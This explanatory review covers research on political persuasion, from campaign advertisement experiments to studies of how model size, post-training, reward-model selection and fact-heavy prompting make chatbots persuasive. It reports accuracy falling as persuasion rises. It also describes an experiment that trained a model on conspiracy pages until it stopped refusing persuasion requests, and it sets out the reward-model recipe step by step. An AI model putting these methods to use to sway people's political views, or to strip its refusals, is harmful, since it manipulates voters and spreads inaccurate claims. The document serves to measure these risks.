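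Coppock and colleagues estimated that the true effects on vote intention had a standard deviation of two points, while Hewitt and colleagues found 0.3 points for 2020. These estimates probably don't conflict, because Coppock and colleagues could not rule out that all the variation in their results was noise. In the *Online Appendix* simulation, which had 1,000 people per trial and no true differences, about half the collections of trials still produced a positive standard deviation, in some cases approaching two points.

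Hewitt and colleagues had more data with which to test theories about content. Student assistants rated each advertisement for features such as its tone, the emotions it aroused, the facts it gave and who delivered the message. The researchers then estimated how much more or less persuasive advertisements with each feature were. Some of the results for vote choice were:

| Feature (difference in effect, points on the 0–100 scale) | 2018 downballot | 2020 downballot | 2020 presidential |
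|---|---|---|---|
| Arouses anger | +3.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Focuses on issues | +2.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Explicitly asks for a vote | +1.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gives facts about a candidate | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Has a Republican messenger | not rated | +1.7 | +0.2 |

Based on the 2018 results, a consultant would have recommended angry advertisements about issues, but that advice would have helped little or not at all in 2020. Only one of 39 tests found a feature that mattered consistently across elections. "Pushy" advertisements, which tell viewers bluntly what to think or do, improved opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably change vote choice. Pushiness was also among the features the assistants agreed on least.

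Together, the main features explained 32% of the true variation in effects on vote choice in 2018, 39% in the 2020 downballot races and none in the presidential race. The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* raised the top of this range from 32% to 39%. Hewitt and colleagues consider even the top of the range unimportant. That seems too dismissive of 39%, but a formula that works only in the election it was fitted to can't help a campaign plan for the next one.

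Nobody randomly assigned these features, so an angry advertisement may have differed from a calm one in many other ways. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, had more control because they used arguments designed for comparison. They used 14 rhetorical devices to argue each side of 12 British policy issues, which made 336 arguments, and asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Appeals to authority did best on average, while personal attacks and metaphors did worst. But persuasiveness varied far more among arguments using the same device than between the averages for each device, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments.

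Experience doesn't seem to help much in picking persuasive messages either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared how well practitioners and laypeople could predict the effects of 172 written messages. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

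Blumenau and Lauderdale found ordinary people's judgement more predictive. In a second experiment, the arguments their first respondents had rated as more persuasive also changed other people's opinions more. The two findings are compatible if one person's guess is mostly noise but the average of many guesses is not. However, a campaign that surveys enough people to get a good average could run an experiment instead.

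The political scientist Druckman describes the whole field of persuasion research as fragmented, with few findings that generalize. If nobody can predict which messages will be better, campaigns have to find them by trial and error, and they face the full diminishing returns to searching.

### From survey effects to votes

These effects come from surveys in which people had just watched an advertisement. To estimate the effect of the same advertisement on television, Hewitt and colleagues used earlier research in which a Senate campaign spends about $200 on advertising for each vote it adds to its lead, and assumed that showing an advertisement once to one voter costs six cents. Each showing would then add 0.0003 votes to the lead, or 0.015 percentage points of vote share. The average survey effect in the 2020 downballot races was 1.51 points, about 100 times the estimated effect of one showing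 on television.

This factor of 100 is rough. The same calculation gives 130 for the presidential race, and 60 with a different study of television advertising. The factor also compares single viewings, whereas a voter in a contested state may see a campaign's advertisements dozens of times. In the study that gives 60, ten extra showings per adult shifted the gap between the presidential candidates by about 0.3 points. A whole campaign can therefore have much more than a hundredth of the effect seen in a survey.

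Hewitt and colleagues argue that small differences between advertisements can still decide close elections, because campaigns show them to millions of people. They simulated a Senate race with five million voters in which a campaign had $1 million for advertising. Making six advertisements, testing them on 20,000 people and airing the apparent winner gained the campaign about 1,500 more votes than airing an average advertisement. The extra advertisements and the testing cost $125,000, or $83 per vote, compared with $200 per vote for buying more airtime. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,000 votes from testing, on top of the 25,000 its advertising would win without it.

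In an electorate of five million, 15,000 votes are 0.3%, so testing on that scale could change the result only if the margin were smaller than that. The simulation leaves out the opponent, who can also test advertisements. It also assumes that every advertisement loses the same proportion of its effect between the survey and election day. Hewitt and colleagues know of no study that has tested this assumption, and the advertisement that does best in a survey might lose its effect faster than the others.

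Coppock and colleagues also argue that small effects could decide a close election. Their experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, so they provide little evidence about the combined effect of all those advertisements.

### How far professional advertisements represent all messages

The advertisements in these studies may have similar effects because they are themselves similar. Hewitt and colleagues analysed only videos that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Campaigns had already judged these videos worth producing, so ideas that seemed hopeless or strange were never tested.

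However, the advertisements ranged from attacks to praise and from amateurish to polished, and their messengers included politicians, health workers and ordinary citizens. The narrow spread in their effects is therefore good evidence that changing these things within a short video makes little difference in a presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues also cite 4,964 experiments on website design in which effects had an SD of 0.043 in standardized units, compared with about 0.03 for the 2018 advertisements. But the website experiments, too, mostly measure variation within a familiar format.

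In the deep canvassing trial on immigration, exchanging personal stories changed the format, and testing the arguments alone, however many times, would not have revealed what the stories added.

In the 2020 presidential race, a five-point effect would be 14 SDs above that of the average advertisement, so no realistic search among similar videos would find one. Only a different kind of message could plausibly have an effect that large. One candidate is conversations with AI chatbots, which researchers have since compared with campaign advertisements. But if voters' prior knowledge is the main obstacle, a new format would still need to tell them something they haven't heard or give them a reason to weigh what they know differently.

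## What model size, training and information add to AI persuasion

Two large projects by overlapping teams have measured how much more persuasive language models become with greater size, further training and different instructions. One used short static texts in the United States, and the other used conversations in Britain. Both measured effects in points on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with a policy position.

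### Model size and static messages

Hackenburg and colleagues used 720 AI messages in their 2024 experiment, three from each of 24 language models on each of the ten issues. Twenty-two of the models were openly available and ranged in size from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave these 22 the same short training in following instructions, so that this training could not explain differences in persuasion. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models in early 2024. Their developers keep the sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and assuming a trillion gave similar results.

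A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points towards its side. Larger models did better, and the gain followed the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

difference in effect between two models = 1.26 × ln(parameters of the larger ÷ parameters of the smaller)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 1.3), and making it ten times larger adds 2.9.

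On this line, a model with 300 billion parameters should be about 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion. But in direct comparisons, neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion. Perhaps the true curve flattens faster than a logarithm at large sizes, though curves with extra bends did not fit the data significantly better than the straight line. The experiment could also easily have missed a true gap of two or three points, which is consistent with the interval for the slope. The researchers planned for only about 350 readers per small model, so if answers have an SD of 30, the gap between a small model and a commercial one has a margin of error of at least 3.4 points.

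The researchers base their argument for a ceiling on task completion, a three-point score for legible, relevant text on the assigned side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no persuasive effect, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict which models persuaded more, nor did any other feature the researchers checked. Once they adjusted for task completion, the advantage of larger models shrank towards zero. Both commercial models already had perfect task completion scores.

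Task completion explains well why the smallest models failed, but it is weak evidence of a ceiling. All competent messages get the same task-completion score, and the researchers did not randomly assign model size or task completion or plan this analysis in advance. They estimated the ceiling at about 12 points but acknowledged that models trained specifically to persuade, which they did not test, might exceed it.

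*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious than its 2024 preprint. The preprint's title included the phrase "log scaling law", which the published version drops. The preprint's abstract described the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller, while the published abstract has "only slightly more persuasive". The published abstract also calls task completion a "potential mediator" of the advantage of size, and concludes that increasing model size "may not" make static messages much more persuasive, where the preprint had "will not".

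Differences between individual messages were larger than most of the differences between models. After allowing for the issue and the model, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, about the difference expected from a fifteenfold increase in model size. Some of this variation must come from small models that occasionally write nonsense, so a campaign using a good model would see less of it. If the campaign could tell which messages were most persuasive, choosing those could still add more than switching to a larger model.

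### Conversation and computing power

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Its three experiments had 42,357 different participants, some of whom took part more than once, bringing the total to 76,977. British adults rated their agreement with a position, talked with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. People in the comparison group mostly talked with an AI about something non-political. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

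Conversation was clearly more persuasive than static text. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the message moved readers 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, though 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1. Smaller earlier studies had found little benefit from interaction.

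Some of the gain may come from quantity, since a nine-minute conversation can fit many more arguments than a 200-word text. This study did not test a much longer static text, which would have shown how much the back-and-forth itself contributes.

The researchers measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. For the open models, this is six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training text. Across all the models, ten times as much compute went with 1.6 more points of persuasion (interval 1.1 to 2.1). Among open models that had all received the same conversational training, the gain was 1.8 points (interval 1.4 to 2.3).

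The three sizes of Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, show how little the data reveal about the top of the curve:

| Llama 3 model | Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Effect (points on the 0–100 agreement scale) | Gain per tenfold compute since the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 720 | 5.2 | |
| 70 billion parameters | 6,300 | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| 405 billion parameters | 36,450 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

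The last increase in model size appears to add much less persuasion than the one before it, but the difference between the two largest models has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the true gap could be zero or two points. A flexible curve predicted the effects of the uniformly trained models somewhat better than a straight line, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it.

Commercial models showed no reliable gain from scale. xAI's Grok-3 had about twelve times the estimated compute of GPT-4o, yet it moved people 9.1 points, compared with 8.6 and 11.8 for two versions of GPT-4o. The estimated slope was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Scale may still matter, because the interval barely includes the slope for the open models, and each company trains its models differently after the initial stage.

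These slopes aren't directly comparable with the one for static messages, because the static slope is based on parameter count and the conversational slope on compute. If developers make a model ten times larger and train it on the same text, compute also rises tenfold, and the slopes imply gains of 2.9 points for static messages and 1.8 for conversation. If they also train it on ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold and the implied gain for conversation is 3.7 points. Which format gains more therefore depends on how developers scale their models. The two projects also used different issues and populations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation may have greater returns to scale, but these slopes can't establish that.

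### Training after the initial stage

The two versions of GPT-4o are the best evidence that post-training can matter more than scale. As far as outsiders know, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions are the same size and differ only in their post-training. Across conditions in the third experiment, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the line fitted to all models, a developer would need about 160 times more compute to get the same gain from scale. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of training helped or whether more of it would help further.

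General post-training in following instructions seems to bring a model up to a competent level, after which more of it adds little persuasiveness. In a pilot for the static-message project, Hackenburg and colleagues compared four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Three had brief training on different public instruction datasets, and the fourth was Meta's own extensively trained version. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

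The British experiments also tested training aimed specifically at persuasion. The successful method used a reward model, which is a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone and the person's change of opinion was on record.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation up to a given point.
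3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This procedure searches for the best message without changing the persuading model. It resembles a campaign's search among advertisements, except that it uses a prediction instead of a survey and repeats the search at every turn.

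Selection added 2.3 points to the open models, which had moved people 7.3 points without it. On the trend line for uniformly trained models, a gain of that size takes nearly twenty times more compute. Selection raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which put it ahead of the 405-billion-parameter version without selection, at 7.6, and about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o.

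Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. The small model can run on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. The experiment doesn't show how well a small model could serve as the reward model, or how well the method would work with much less data.

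For commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points on average to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models write very similar drafts, so the reward model has little to choose between. If so, drafting more replies would help only slightly. Going from 12 drafts to 20 raises the gain from selection by about 15% if the drafts' effects follow a bell curve and the scoring is perfect. Greater variety might help more. The procedure compared only drafts written under the same instructions, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect choosing among drafts written under different instructions to work better.

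The researchers also trained the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Many of those conversations may have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so imitating them would teach a model little about persuading anyone else.

A more recent experiment, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found almost the reverse. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy web pages, which made it stop refusing requests for persuasive text, and then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization, which trained the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had changed more minds. They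 saved the model after each stage, and 835 Americans read static texts on ten issues from one of the three versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 SD compared with the conspiracy stage alone. Preference optimization added a further 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Persuasion may have levelled off, or the model may have had little new to learn, because Dalmiere and colleagues drew the preference pairs from the same collection of arguments they had used for fine-tuning. With about 175 people per group, the experiment also can't rule out a gain of 0.2 SD from preference optimization.

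The two results on supervised fine-tuning may be compatible because the models had different starting points. In Britain, the models could already converse competently before the researchers tried to make them more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues started from a model that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, so training it on good arguments may have repaired damage as well as added skill. They could not separate these two effects because they did not test a version that skipped the conspiracy stage.

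The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues is also hard to generalize from because of an odd result. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral texts did, even though the researchers asked for persuasive writing and tailored it to each reader. In the static-message project, by contrast, GPT-4-Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study, meaning they had not publicly committed to an analysis before seeing the data.

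### How much information the model supplies

In each British conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful instruction told it to present many facts and a lot of evidence, and raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The table shows results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models, and it counts only checkable claims.

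| Instruction | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points on the 0–100 agreement scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Use any mixture of strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic instruction | 4.3 | 0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
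| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Deep canvassing may still work when humans do it, despite its poor result here. The chatbot was instructed to focus on drawing out the person's views before making any argument, which left less time for persuasion in a conversation of about seven turns. Santoro and colleagues had found that listening does not itself make a conversation more persuasive. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to tell stories about. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to such strategies when a human uses them.

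Averaged across the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The pattern was the same when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the counts.

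This fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that specific messages about Biden and Trump persuaded more than vague ones. It also suggests how AI could persuade people more than advertising can. A thirty-second advertisement has room for only a few facts, but a chatbot can produce a relevant one whenever the person raises an objection.

Returns to information also seem to diminish. In three earlier rounds of conversations, the instruction to use facts added about six claims and raised persuasion by 1.4 to 2.7 points. In the third experiment, it added 17 claims but raised persuasion by only 2.8 points. The later models differed in other ways, so this comparison is rough. Still, the twentieth fact in a nine-minute conversation probably matters less than the second, especially if the model starts with its best ones.

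The number of claims is also a poor guide to which model will persuade best. Here are the four commercial models from the third experiment, with and without the instruction to use facts:

| Model | Claims, other instructions | Effect, other instructions | Claims, told to use facts | Effect, told to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 22.3 | 15.5 |
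| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 11.8 | 27.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 35.3 | 11.8 |

Every model became more persuasive when told to use facts. Grok-3 made the most claims but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer version of GPT-4o. Persuasion presumably also depends on which facts a model chooses, whether they answer the person's actual doubts and how clearly it explains them. However, experiments in 2026 found that telling models to use facts makes some of them less persuasive.

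Because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, they can be confident that telling a model to use facts increased persuasion. They can be less confident that the facts themselves were responsible, since the instruction may also have changed the model's tone or how directly it argued. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) checked this by taking facts away in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which studied persuasion about candidates rather than policies. In experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

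In the United States, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, and the chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about ten points. When Lin and colleagues told a chatbot not to use facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive. This strengthens the case that much of the persuasive effect comes from information, though a chatbot that must avoid facts may also be less persuasive because it sounds evasive.

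The smaller American effects fit Broockman and Kalla's account of prior knowledge. But three elections aren't enough to establish that prior knowledge explains the difference, because the countries also differ in many other ways, including how strongly people identify with a party.

### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate.

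The share of accurate claims was much lower in some of the most persuasive conditions. It fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% under instructions to use facts for the March 2025 GPT-4o, from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5, and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Reward-model selection lowered the open models' accuracy by only two percentage points. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries.

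Among uniformly trained models, ten times more compute was associated with greater persuasion and an increase of about five percentage points in the share of claims that were accurate. Training the open models on successful conversations also made them more accurate, but had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

The evidence suggests that false claims are not what makes chatbots persuasive, so a rule that forced them to be accurate might not make them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared conditions with the same total number of claims, and those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the experiments. In the third experiment, an additional accurate claim was associated with 0.3 points of persuasion, and an additional inaccurate one with almost none. So inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A model that tries to produce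 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of good ones, or makes mistakes that a slower persuader would avoid.

The researchers also tried to test this directly by telling the largest Llama model to make up information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points compared with the normal instruction to use facts, a difference that could be chance. But the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, far too little to reveal whether false claims persuade. A well-chosen lie might still be very effective, since someone who invents facts can pick the ones that would matter most to the listener. The experiments do suggest that an AI doesn't need to lie to achieve effects of this size.

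### Combining the methods

Someone who wanted to change opinions would combine the best model, the best instructions, reward-model selection and personal data. To estimate the effect of doing so, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination of conditions would be, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They made each prediction without using that conversation's own result. People in the selected conversations moved 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all the conversations.

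The maximum was much larger among people who initially disagreed with the position, at 26.1 points in the accepted manuscript and 26.5 in the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Both versions report it as 74.3% higher than an average of 15.2, which works out to 26.5. Part of the difference from the overall average arises because people who start out opposed have more room to move on the scale.

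The 15.9-point effect is barely larger than the effects of simpler combinations. GPT-4.5 moved people 15.5 points when instructed to use facts, and the March 2025 GPT-4o moved them 15.4. Those averages include conversations without reward-model selection or personal data. Personalization added only 0.4 points on average across the experiments, and selection added little to commercial models, so it is not surprising that including both barely raised the maximum. The other methods in this study add little once a strong model is told to use evidence.

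But 15.9 points is the best result among the combinations these researchers tried, and it doesn't establish an upper limit on persuasion. The models that produced it date from early 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Hackenburg and colleagues forecast only 3.2 additional points for a model with a hundred times the compute, assuming that post-training stays the same. The most persuasive model they tested, on average, was the newer GPT-4o, whose advantage over its predecessor came from training changes unknown outside OpenAI. Of all the inputs, post-training therefore has the weakest evidence of levelling off. Its effect is also the hardest to extrapolate, because there is no scale for measuring how much post-training a model has had.

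## Whether AI persuades better than campaign advertisements and expert humans

If the best human persuaders are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. Experiments with models released before mid-2025 mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In late 2022, Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested short policy messages on 4,829 Americans for *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved support by about two to four points on a 0 to 100 scale, roughly as much as messages by ordinary people.

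*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight American political consultants. Both wrote messages of under 200 words about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether elections are rigged. GPT-4's messages moved readers 3.0 points further than the consultants' when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points further when arguing against one. But its advantage came from right-leaning messages, and all eight consultants were Democrats. They did about as well as GPT-4 when arguing their own side. Consultants may also do better when they have weeks to work on a message or write in a more familiar format.

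In *This House Debates AI*, raters judged 100 debates between Llama 3.1 and 20 experienced human debaters, and the model won 51.2% of them.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 SD more persuasive than humans, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied more than chance would explain, so AI may have been more persuasive in some settings and less in others. The analysis that combined model, format and subject implies that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that 12 results are too few for so many factors.

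The review covers studies found in a May 2025 search, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single static text, which gives an AI no chance to answer objections.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In one, run in August 2025, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. All four models in that experiment raised support more than the video did.

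These effects are far larger than those of the election advertisements Hewitt and colleagues analysed, which moved vote choice by a few points at most. The human-made video also had a large effect, so much of the difference must come from the topic rather than AI. People presumably change their minds more easily about a tuition rule than about a presidential candidate.

The other chatbots argued against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and increased the share of people not in favour by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 9.7 points from an earlier study. They reweighted it to match the new participants, which reduced it to 5.9 points. This two-fifths reduction is surprising because the two samples differed only slightly on the characteristics the researchers measured. The chatbots' lead is 7.7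 points with the reweighted estimate but 3.9 with the original. The immigration result is more trustworthy because it comes from a single randomized experiment.

Neither comparison shows that AI writes better arguments than campaigns do. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, while a narrator can read only about 150 words in a minute. In the British experiments, conversation was also more persuasive than static text by the same model, so part of the chatbots' lead over the video probably comes from the format.

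Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive on average in both experiments, and Grok 4 was usually the least. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The top and bottom of the ranking were similar across issues, but many of the gaps between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The ranking also averages results from two prompts, and some models' persuasiveness depended heavily on which prompt was used.

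Half of the chatbots received a basic instruction to persuade. The other half received the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments, which was to use facts and evidence.

| Model and date of experiment | Basic prompt (pp change in share agreeing) | Information prompt (pp change in share agreeing) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
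| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1, August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect. The November estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of two to five points, but GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with this prompt in the larger August experiment, and chance would not easily explain that drop. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be noise. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model in November with the basic prompt, so testing only with the information prompt would have badly underestimated its persuasiveness.

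To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by calling a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the basic prompt. But a chatbot may be more likely to urge action once someone has begun to agree, so the urging could result from persuasion rather than cause it.

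### World-class debaters and professional canvassers

Comparing AI and human skill fairly requires testing both in the same format. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026 in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, whose revised version is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

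In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, legalizing assisted suicide and raising the state pension age. The debaters had chosen these positions by vote as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to use information.

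The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The median canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations.

| Persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points on the 0–100 agreement scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 |
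| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
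| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | | Instruction to use information | about 12.9 |

About the top tenth of the 1,154 online workers who entered the tournament went on to face the AI, which beat them by 5.6 points. The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.1 to 6.1.

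During the coaching, debaters could talk with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in a transcript. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 points (interval −0.5 to 2.5), and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive in that experiment.

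After an adjustment for chance, even the most persuasive human moved people only an estimated 9.9 points, four fewer than AI did in the same experiments. The researchers detected no differences in persuasiveness among the elite debaters, but each had only about 18 conversations, so modest differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

Human skill appears to have diminishing returns here. Careful selection, or years of competition and paid research, raised the effect from about five points to seven or eight, and intensive coaching added little. AI passed the ceiling of around ten points that the human results alone might reasonably have suggested, in the same format, with the same issues and the same kind of audience.

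### Writing at human speed

AI had the advantage of writing longer replies faster. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. The researchers therefore slowed one group of AI persuaders to about 92 seconds per reply and shortened their messages to about 51 words. These persuaders were as persuasive as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points. The limits reduced AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points.

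They also reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation or felt understood also fell, but only about half as much. This suggests that most of AI's advantage comes from supplying more material.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Judging by the size of their reported increase, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims or persuaded people in other ways. The slowed AI was also told to concentrate on information, which may be a poor strategy in 50-word messages. A different prompt might have made it more persuasive than the debaters.

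The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each matters. A campaign could give human persuaders some of the same advantage by letting them paste prepared passages. The researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply.

Speech would also reduce AI's advantage in volume. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute in text, including time for reading and thinking, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. Canvassers and debaters have mostly trained for speaking, so the experiment tested their expertise in an unfamiliar medium. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that voice, video and face-to-face conversation might produce different results, though they cite Santoro and colleagues' null result on listening as a reason to doubt this.

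They also note that the paid participants had agreed to hold these conversations, and that other experts, such as salespeople, negotiators or politicians, might do better than the people tested. All the persuaders were strangers, and AI might not beat a friend or doctor someone already trusts. AI's lead was also smaller among people who already leaned towards the position, at 3.7 points for the 75th percentile of initial agreement compared with 8.7 for the 25th.

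### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Relative to a conversation on an unrelated subject, AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence.

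The researchers describe AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anything from zero to 12.8 pence. The 10.8 pence difference is more reliable, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. It is unknown whether AI would have a similar lead in raising monthly donations, since giving away part of a £1 bonus costs people very little.

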